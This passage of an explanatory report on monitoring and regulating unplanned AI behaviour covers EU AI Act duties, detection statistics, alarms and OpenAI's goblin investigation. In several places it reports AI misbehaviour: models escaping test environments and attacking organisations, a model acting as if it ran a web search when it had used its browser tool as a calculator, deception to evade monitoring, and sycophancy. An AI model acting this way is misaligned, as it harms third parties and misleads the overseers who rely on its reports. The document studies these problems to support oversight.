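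The best reading is therefore that Articles 72 and 73 are in force but bind nobody until 2 December 2027. This is an inference from the Act's structure, and a cautious lawyer could object that the legislators could have postponed Chapter IX but did not. A provider that wants to be safe can start monitoring now.

Many systems will still be exempt in December 2027. Article 111 exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date until its design changes significantly. According to the amending law's preamble, once one unit has been lawfully supplied, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. If the software company sells its first loan tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, the bank could use it for years without anyone having a duty under Article 72. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.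 The exemption also gives a provider a reason to hesitate before redesigning a system to remove an unplanned behaviour, because a significant redesign would trigger the full duties.

### Who can enforce them

National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They can demand documents, carry out inspections, order corrections and take a system off the market. For a bank's loan tool, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor.

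The Digital Omnibus gave much of this work to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Office alone supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems that financial institutions provide. The bank's assistant runs on another company's model, so national authorities still supervise it. If the bank had bought a finished assistant from the company that trained the model, the AI Office would supervise the seller, and the bank's national authority would supervise the bank.

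This split could cause delays. A national authority that suspects a fault in a system under the AI Office has to ask the Office to assess it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

Once the Office acts, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain the system, and can fine a company that refuses up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. It can also order a company to keep its data, which is particularly useful for emergent behaviour because the evidence may disappear when the provider replaces a model or clears its logs. A customer who notices a pattern can complain to the Office, which may act on the complaint.

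It is less certain that the AI Office has enough staff to use its new powers. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The amended Act promises the Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget.

### Duties on the most capable models

A separate set of duties already applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure, and track and report serious incidents. The bank's assistant may well run on such a model, in which case the model's provider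 has these duties even though the assistant itself is not high-risk.

The AI Act's obligations for model providers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An implementing law in force since 10 August 2026 governs how providers must open a model to the Commission's evaluators and how the Commission selects independent experts (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

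The Act's panel of independent experts can also prompt the Commission to act. If a simple majority of the panel votes to issue an alert about a model, the Commission may demand information, evaluate the model and request measures. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* adds that an alert can lead the Commission to place a model in the systemic-risk class.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in detail what providers should do. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then rely on it to show that they comply, although the European Union describes the Act's codes as having "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. Signatories undertake to monitor their models after release, to give outside evaluators access, and to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases as well as in their own records. Searching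 outside sources makes sense because outsiders raise most of the failures that become public.

The Code also deals with the problem of many hands. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In the bank's arrangement, the board's audit committee would have oversight, the person with the decision right would own the risk, Duarte would do the monitoring, and the auditors would provide assurance. The provider must describe the allocation in its published safety framework and give each person staff, money, information and computing power. Unlike Article 72, the Code covers the monitor's budget as well as her title.

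### How fast companies must report

Three US states have passed laws regulating developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

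In Europe, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had a security reporting duty since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the rules. The table compares the main reporting duties.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The national authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days; 10 if someone has died; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
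| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
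| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | National cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning; 72 for a fuller notice |

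The laws' different definitions of a reportable incident matter more than their different deadlines. Under the AI Act, every serious incident involves harm or a breach of rights. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident do too, but the state also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A Californian developer may therefore have to report a behaviour before it has hurt anyone. California also lets members of the public report incidents directly to the emergency office.

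All these time limits depend on somebody monitoring the system. The 15 days, or 72 hours, start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so it gains time by staying unaware unless another rule requires it to look for incidents. Article 72 will require this for high-risk systems. SB 53 leaves more of this to the developer, which has to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### What a mature set of duties looks like

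The law on algorithmic trading is much more precise. Software places orders on European exchanges far faster than people can follow. *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which has applied since January 2018, sets out how trading firms must monitor this software.

The firm must monitor its algorithms in real time while they are sending orders. This is done by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk-control staff who do not report to the trader and can challenge him. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be able at any time to reach someone who does. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader and client each order came from.

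The regulation makes the trading firm fully responsible for all of this, even when it outsources or buys its trading systems. The AI Act gives the provider the main role and the deployer a supporting one, which makes sense because only the provider can retrain the model. But the provider of the loan tool sees little of what happens at the bank. The trading rules put responsibility on whoever runs the system and can stop it, and the bank assigned the monitoring of its assistant in the same way.

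The five-second alert would not have worked unchanged in the Act. A trading firm can define a suspicious order in advance by setting numerical limits on price and volume, but nobody at the bank could have set a limit that the refund tip would cross. Cancelling unexecuted orders also does little damage to anyone else, while switching off an assistant in the middle of a conversation may strand a customer whose card has been stolen. The rest of the design does carry over: a named person, a second, independent reviewer, a switch that works, and a record of where each action came from.

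### Unwelcome behaviour below the threshold

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Much unplanned behaviour, including the refund tip and the goblins, would fall far short of this threshold. But the fundamental-rights category is broader than it first appears. If the loan tool gave better scores to applicants who write fluently, and this amounted to unlawful discrimination by ethnic origin, the provider would have to report it even though nobody was injured and each decision looked reasonable.

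Article 20 requires action when a system stops conforming to the Act, and the deployer's duty to suspend use depends on a risk to health, safety or rights. Article 72 has the widest reach because it requires the provider to keep collecting data even when nothing has gone wrong, but the purpose is still to check compliance with the Act's technical requirements. If the loan tool started adding unrequested household budgeting advice to its rejection letters, the provider could find this in its data, conclude that the tool still met every requirement, and do nothing further. Misleading advice might break consumer-protection law, which the Act leaves in place, but the bank and the provider would decide whether the advice is welcome.

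Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, complains that OpenAI has no standard for reporting misbehaviour by its models, and that one recent case fell below the Act's threshold. He is right to worry about minor misbehaviour, because it often comes before something worse. But if companies had to report every odd pattern, an office of 140 people could not keep up. A company can instead keep its own log of everything below the threshold, as the bank does, and let auditors read it.

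### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model. After that, no central operator sees the conversations or can change the copies already in use.

How the Act treats open-source AI systems depends on how people use them. Article 2 exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's prohibited practices, or are subject to its transparency rules. A loan tool built on an open model is therefore still high-risk, and whoever supplies it has the same duties as any other provider. The monitoring duties would normally not apply to an assistant like the bank's if it were released under such a licence. Someone who runs a model at home for personal use is not a deployer under the Act.

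Article 55 still applies to open models with systemic risk. The developer must track and report serious incidents but has no logs of how people use downloaded copies, so it has to depend on reports from users, researchers and journalists. It also cannot withdraw a copy from somebody else's server. The European Union acknowledges this difficulty in a related rule, its new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The corrective steps expected of a provider under that ban take account of how it released the system, and the law gives open-source release as an example.

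When a bank runs an open model on its own machines, its monitoring as deployer matters more, because nobody upstream can do it. The bank is also better equipped to monitor, because the model changes only when the bank changes it and the bank holds every log.

### Testing, and the Commission's inquiries

The first real test of how far the Act reaches concerns behaviour that appeared before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Nobody had planned either incident, and the people affected had no part in the tests.

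The Commission began to use its new powers in August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that it had asked leading developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, though the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name them. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models,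 and one question is whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission may do so in December or January. It also relays a spokesperson's statement that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

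The companies' strongest legal defence is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion covers both incidents, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act gives the Commission several possible grounds for acting. The exclusion covers only activity before a model is on the market, so it would not protect a test of a model that customers were already using. It also does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but this is a weaker ground. Although the agents reached the real world, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The duty to assess and reduce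 systemic risk is more promising, because the Act's preamble describes it as applying throughout a model's lifecycle. If a company already sells a model in this class, the Commission can ask whether its risk assessment considered how it tests the next version. For a new model that no customer has used, the exclusion looks hard to get round.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. A rule that covers some escapes but not others, depending on which models were in the test, gives testers little guidance on whom to notify.

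The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because researchers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a duty to report every failed test would discourage them from running any. But that reasoning holds only if the test stays inside the laboratory. California's SB 53 partly covers the period before release. It requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

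## Detecting an unplanned behaviour and finding its cause

The bank learned of the refund tip because a branch clerk filled in a form. The bank's dashboard had shown nothing unusual, since the tip didn't affect any of the figures on it. The assistant still answered quickly, settled most questions without staff and rarely set off a content filter. Metrics cover only what someone thought to measure, and the bank had no metric for unrequested advice about refunds.

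Convenience and pressure narrow the search further. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search wherever data are easy to get, and Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a means of control. If the bank paid its team by the share of conversations that never reach a human, an assistant that made it tiresome to reach one would look like a success. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework drawn from workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, cites a review by Naveed and colleagues in which most monitoring practices tracked technical quantities such as speed and accuracy, and few covered fairness, privacy or the effect on the business.

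Even a well-chosen metric needs a baseline. If the assistant was already giving the refund tip when the bank began counting refunds, the bank will regard the extra refunds as normal.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a behaviour appears in one in 10,000 conversations. A test of 3,000 random conversations has about a 74% chance (0.9999^3000) of missing it, yet a service that handles ten million conversations a day will produce it about 1,000 times daily.

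The same reasoning shows how much a clean test does establish. Let p be the true rate of the behaviour and n the number of conversations tested. The chance of seeing no case at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean conversations the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, so a system that handles ten million conversations a day could still produce up to 10,000 cases daily. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean conversations.

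The rule assumes that the tester draws conversations independently and at random from real use, and that the reviewer recognises every case. If the reviewer catches only half the cases, the bound doubles to 6/n. The second assumption is the weaker one for unplanned behaviour, because a reviewer who isn't looking for refund tips will read one and move on, and will notice a pattern only after several cases.

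In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that they would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour in their audit only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new kinds. With about 700,000 answers, the lowest rate they could count on detecting was 0.00286%, or roughly 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given 1 in 233,000.

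### Ways of searching more widely

Releasing a system in stages lets a company collect more conversations without exposing everyone to the risk. Jönsson and colleagues describe a sequence from trial to limited product to full rollout, with thresholds set in advance that a system must meet before it moves on. Setting them in advance matters because a team keen to launch can explain away almost any result afterwards. If the service with ten million daily conversations gave a new version to 1% of its traffic, it would collect 100,000 conversations on the first day, including about ten cases of the one-in-10,000 behaviour.

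A company can first deploy a system to its own staff. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures into new tests. Versions that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

Staged release works poorly for behaviour that takes a long time or many participants to appear. Two weeks with a few thousand customers will not reveal a habit that customers take months to form, or a crowding effect like the one Ezaki and colleagues found among routing agents, which appears only when many participants act on the same advice. Someone also still has to read a sample of the conversations, because the thresholds cover only the metrics somebody chose, and a stage can pass them all while the assistant hands out refund tips.

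A company can find out what a new model does differently by giving it conversations the old model had. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and AI graders counted 20 familiar kinds. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

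Models rarely recognise this exercise as a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a web search, and the audit would have caught this "calculator hacking" before the model's release. That is encouraging, but it is only one success, it was achieved in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

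The forecasts of how often known misbehaviour would occur were less dependable. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

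OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The method tests one reply at a time, and old conversations cannot show how people will use a new feature.

The bank could run a small version of this whenever the provider announces a new model. It would replay 30,000 masked conversations through the old and new models, then use software to rank every phrase by how much more often the new model uses it. The ranking could reveal a change involving refunds even if nobody had thought to look for one. But some phrases would stand out by chance. If the software checks 50,000 phrases and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of looking unusual by luck, someone will have to review about 50 false leads.

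**Clustering conversations.** Privacy rules keep many companies from letting staff browse conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, in which a model does the reading. It works in four steps:

1. The model notes attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, language and length.
2. Software groups conversations that resemble one another.
3. The model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details.
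4. The model arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

Analysts see only the groups, not the conversations, except when safety staff need to review an account. The accompanying paper, *Clio*, reports that the tool reconstructed the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups containing private data. In September 2024 the tool exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Checking conversations individually would have missed the network, because no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

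To protect privacy, the tool hides any group with too few users or conversations. New behaviours start in groups that small, so the tool would hide them at first. Grouping by topic also makes a manner of speaking harder to detect. Mentions of goblins in answers about tax, cooking and code would be scattered over thousands of groups, unless an analyst had told the tool to record figures of speech. The refund tip might show up indirectly, as a growing group of customers asking for their fees back.

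**Reports from users and staff.** Users and staff notice problems that no one was looking for, but a company can struggle to tell real faults from ordinary complaints. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate infrastructure bugs.

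Much the same thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic had made three changes that affected different parts of its traffic at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, neither staff use nor Anthropic's tests reproduced the faults. One change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed that this instruction had lowered quality by 3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. Anthropic promised that more employees would use the exact version that customers get, which would let them report faults that don't exist in the internal test version.

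Most annoyed users never file a report, but their replies often show that something is wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, decide whether the model had caused it, and group the results. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one of them, the assistant could have just taken the next step, but it ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted it to, which would have looked polite in any single message.

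A search for user displeasure will not find behaviour that users enjoy, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. It would miss the refund tip for the same reason. It also depends on the reactions of the person typing, so it would rarely detect harm to a joint account holder who never sees the conversation.

**Outside incident databases.** The bank can search public databases of AI failures for cases involving assistants like its own, which may reveal a fault its own customers haven't met yet. These databases depend on news coverage, and each applies its own criteria, as Rao and colleagues note, so counts from different databases aren't comparable. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never produce a case worth recording. Newspapers are also unlikely to report good behaviour, such as a bank's assistant giving truthful advice about overdraft fees,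 so the databases will probably miss it.

### An alarm for small, lasting rises

Once somebody has named a behaviour, software can count it every day. The obvious alarm is a daily limit, but a daily limit is bad at catching a small rise that persists. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the day's count, and k is a reference value a little above the normal average. S starts at zero, grows on days when x is above k and shrinks on days when x is below k. Taking the maximum with zero stops a run of quiet days from pushing S below zero, which would hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when S passes a chosen threshold, h.

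Suppose the bank normally receives 100 requests for fee refunds a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and the tip raises the average to 110. The bank sets k at 105, halfway between the two, and h at 50. The first ten days after the rise might go like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests (x) | 112 | 104 | 118 | 109 | 97 | 121 | 108 | 115 | 111 | 113 |
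| S | 7 | 6 | 19 | 23 | 15 | 31 | 34 | 44 | 50 | 58 |

The alarm sounds on day 10. A daily limit of 130, three standard deviations above normal, would not have triggered at all, because the busiest day had 121 requests. At the new average, each day has about a 2.3% chance of exceeding 130, so the daily limit has a 79% chance of missing the rise for ten days and a 50% chance for thirty.

With a lower threshold, the bank detects the rise sooner but gets more false alarms. The next table gives long-run averages, assuming the counts follow a bell curve and each day is independent of the last. The final column applies if the bank watches 200 such series, for different topics, phrases and customer groups.

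| Alarm rule | Days to detect the rise | Days between false alarms, one series | False alarms a week, 200 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily count above 130 | 44 | 741 | 1.9 |
| S above 50 | 10 | 930 | 1.5 |
| S above 40 | 8 | 336 | 4.2 |
| S above 30 | 6 | 118 | 11.9 |

With a threshold of 50, the cumulative sum is about four times as fast as the daily limit and gives slightly fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 30 saves four more days but gives twelve false alarms. If each takes half a day to investigate, they would fill more than a full working week for Duarte's two half-time analysts, who would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

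In practice, overdraft questions cluster before payday, which makes false alarms more common than the table shows, so the bank should compare each day with the same point in earlier months. A daily limit is still useful for catching sudden jumps. If requests rose suddenly to 150 a day, the limit would almost certainly trigger an alarm on the first day, when S would have reached only about 45.

Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code is a reason to count complaints separately for each model version and customer group. If a fault affects a tenth of customers and raises their complaints by half, total complaints rise by only 5%.

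### Tracing a pattern through a group of agents

An alarm based on the total for a whole population of software agents does not show which agents are responsible. This will matter more as agents interact with each other more often. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says it is plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those involving people, and notes that existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

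Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, proposes a system that records what agents do, detects when the group starts breaking a norm, works out which agents contributed most and intervenes against those. (MAS stands for multi-agent systems.)

The record is a ledger to which each agent submits, at every step, the time, its identity, its reward, and short digital fingerprints of what it observed and did. Servers link these entries so that any change to an old one can be detected. Software then looks for influence between events by testing statistically whether one event helps to predict a later one, and connects the two if the result is strong enough.

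The system divides responsibility for a harmful event by following the links back from it. Each link multiplies a path's weight by 0.8, so recent and direct influences count for more. If agent A is one link away and agent B is two, their weights are 0.8 and 0.64. A's share is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.64), or 56%, and B's is 44%. These shares depend on prediction, which is weaker evidence than an experiment because two agents that react to the same outside event can appear to influence each other.

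The detector computes a cumulative sum for each norm from a measure such as the inequality of rewards or the length of a queue, and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold. The threshold rises after each alarm and falls slowly between alarms, until alarms occur at a rate the designer has chosen. This controls false alarms, but a violation that nobody corrects will gradually raise the threshold and make the detector less sensitive to it.

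Alqithami gives h/(Δ − δ) as an upper limit on the average delay before an alarm, where Δ is the size of the rise and δ is the gap between the normal average and k. In the bank's example, this is 50/(10 − 5), or 10 days. The true average is about 10.4 days, slightly above the limit, so the formula is better treated as a rule of thumb.

After an alarm, the system ranks agents by their recent responsibility and deals with the worst offenders in escalating steps:

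- It first lowers their rewards for 25 steps, in proportion to their responsibility.
- If an agent incurs two such penalties within 100 seconds, the system patches it with a small program that blocks the forbidden actions.
- If agents appear to be colluding, the system weakens the connection between them.
- Three separate alarms within 300 seconds freeze the agents' learning and call in a human operator.

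Alqithami proves that the long-run share of violations stays below αH/(λH − g), where α is the chosen alarm rate, H the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ the penalty per step and g the most an offender can gain. This limit is meaningful only when it is below 100%. With the paper's values of 0.05 for α and 25 for H, αH is 1.25, so the total penalty λH must exceed g by more than 1.25 units of reward.

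The paper tested the idea in 87,480 simulated runs of two simple games. In one, agents request shares of a limited resource, and a request near the maximum breaks the norm. In the other, agents contribute to a common fund, and contributing too little breaks the norm. Some runs included agents that turned hostile at step 200. The system reduced violations in 96% of the 324 combinations of settings, compared with agents that learned without supervision. The median reduction was 11.9%, and total reward barely changed. After agents turned hostile, the median delay before an alarm was 71 steps. When a tenth of the agents were hostile and the system produced a ranking, the agent ranked most responsible was hostile in 97% of cases.

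The reductions are modest in absolute terms. With 50 agents in the resource game and no hostile ones, the violation rate fell from 75% to 63%. Patching produced nearly all of this reduction, since versions that only detected violations or only cut rewards did no better than no supervision. Attribution was also necessary, because it identified which agents to patch. With 500 agents and no hostile ones, the improvement shrank to 1.5%. A fixed rule that capped every request removed all violations and left the agents with more total reward than the full system did, so it is the better choice where a designer can write such a cap.

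The larger limit for detecting unplanned behaviour is that designers must declare every norm in advance. The system can find a harmful pattern that no single agent was built to produce, but only if someone has already described the harm. Like the cumulative-sum alarm, it is a tool for following up a behaviour that has already been named. The ledger's security is also untested, because the simulations used an ordinary log instead.

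### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's account of why ChatGPT's answers mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins more often is the best public record of tracing an unplanned behaviour to its cause. No test or training metric had detected the increase. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

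OpenAI's early view that the rise was not especially alarming was reasonable as a judgement about harm. A large relative rise in a rare word can still be tiny in absolute terms, since going from 1 answer in 10,000 to 2.75 is also a rise of 175%. But OpenAI was wrong to treat a small effect as a reason not to look for a cause. The count showed that something in training was favouring these words, and the next model would go through similar training. Keeping a cumulative sum running on the word "goblin" would have taken almost no effort.

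The second analysis, after GPT-5.4 came out, looked at where the creatures appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have been spread more evenly.

The concentration of creature words in the Nerdy setting doesn't alone identify a cause, because people who choose that setting may talk more about fantasy games, and its instructions asked for playful language. OpenAI therefore examined the training process, using its coding tool Codex to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same task that did not. Keeping the task the same removes the effect of the topic. The Nerdy reward signal stood out in this comparison, scoring the answers with creature words higher in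 76.2% of the datasets.

This explained the goblins under the Nerdy setting but not the ones elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. The researchers tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the model had learned a general habit from a reward meant for one setting.

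Reused answers also carried the habit into later training. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data. It mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Staff noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex. OpenAI added an instruction there forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this wording appeared twice in the prompt.

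The return of the goblins supports OpenAI's explanation. If the Nerdy instructions had been producing them directly, a model without that setting should have produced few. This is not proof, because OpenAI does not report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. OpenAI also does not explain why a signal meant to reward nerdiness scored goblins higher than other playful images.

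### What a deployer can find out by itself

The bank cannot inspect rewards or training data, but it can narrow down the cause before it calls the provider. Duarte's analysts traced the first refund tip to the week of a model update. This timing suggests that the update was the cause, but if the bank had also rewritten the assistant's instructions that week, telling it to be "more helpful about fees", either change could be responsible.

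The analysts can separate the two by replaying 500 old questions about overdraft fees in four combinations, pairing the old and new models with the old and new instructions. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Tip in 3 of 500 answers | Tip in 6 of 500 answers |
| New model | Tip in 198 of 500 answers | Tip in 211 of 500 answers |

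Here the model update caused nearly all of the change, so restoring the old instructions would have little effect. If the tip had been common only in the bottom right-hand cell, the cause would have been the combination of the two changes, and the bank could have removed the tip by rewriting one sentence. The test requires access to the old model, so the bank should run it before the provider withdraws that version.

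Duarte can then send the table and the masked examples to the provider's engineer. The engineer can look for a reward signal that scores answers with the tip higher than answers to the same question without it. OpenAI found the source of the goblins this way.

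## Judging whether the behaviour is good or bad

The bank can learn what causes the refund tip and still not know whether to welcome it. If the provider's engineer finds a reward signal that favours helpful extra information, that will explain why the assistant mentions refunds, but the bank's finance and customer-relations departments will disagree about the tip as much as before. Before they can judge the tip, they need to agree on what would make it good or bad.

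### Standards a judge can apply

The written specification is the easiest standard to apply, because a judge can look for a clause that requires or forbids the behaviour. But specifications often have no such clause for unplanned behaviour, and any clause still needs interpreting. Whitson, following the philosopher Wittgenstein, points out that rules do not specify how they should be applied. An instruction to discuss only the bank's products might permit the refund tip, since an overdraft is a product, or forbid it, since a refund isn't.

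A judge can also ask what the system is for. The bank's assistant exists to answer customers' questions and to save staff time. The tip helps answer customers' questions but uses staff time, because someone has to handle the requests.

Effects on users include what they gain or lose, what they come to believe and what they do next. Effects on people outside the exchange need a separate check because those people leave no ratings. In the bank's case, these people include customers who never open the app and so don't hear about refunds.

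The last standard is what users would endorse on reflection, if they knew the facts and had time to think. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, uses a related idea. It defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it leaves people with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or acting against their own values. Relying on the assistant's advice isn't disempowering in itself. Judging behaviour by what users would endorse on reflection respects their own values, but this is much harder to observe than a rating.

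### One behaviour, several verdicts

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister. Most people would think she was wrong, but the chatbot tells her she did the right thing. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

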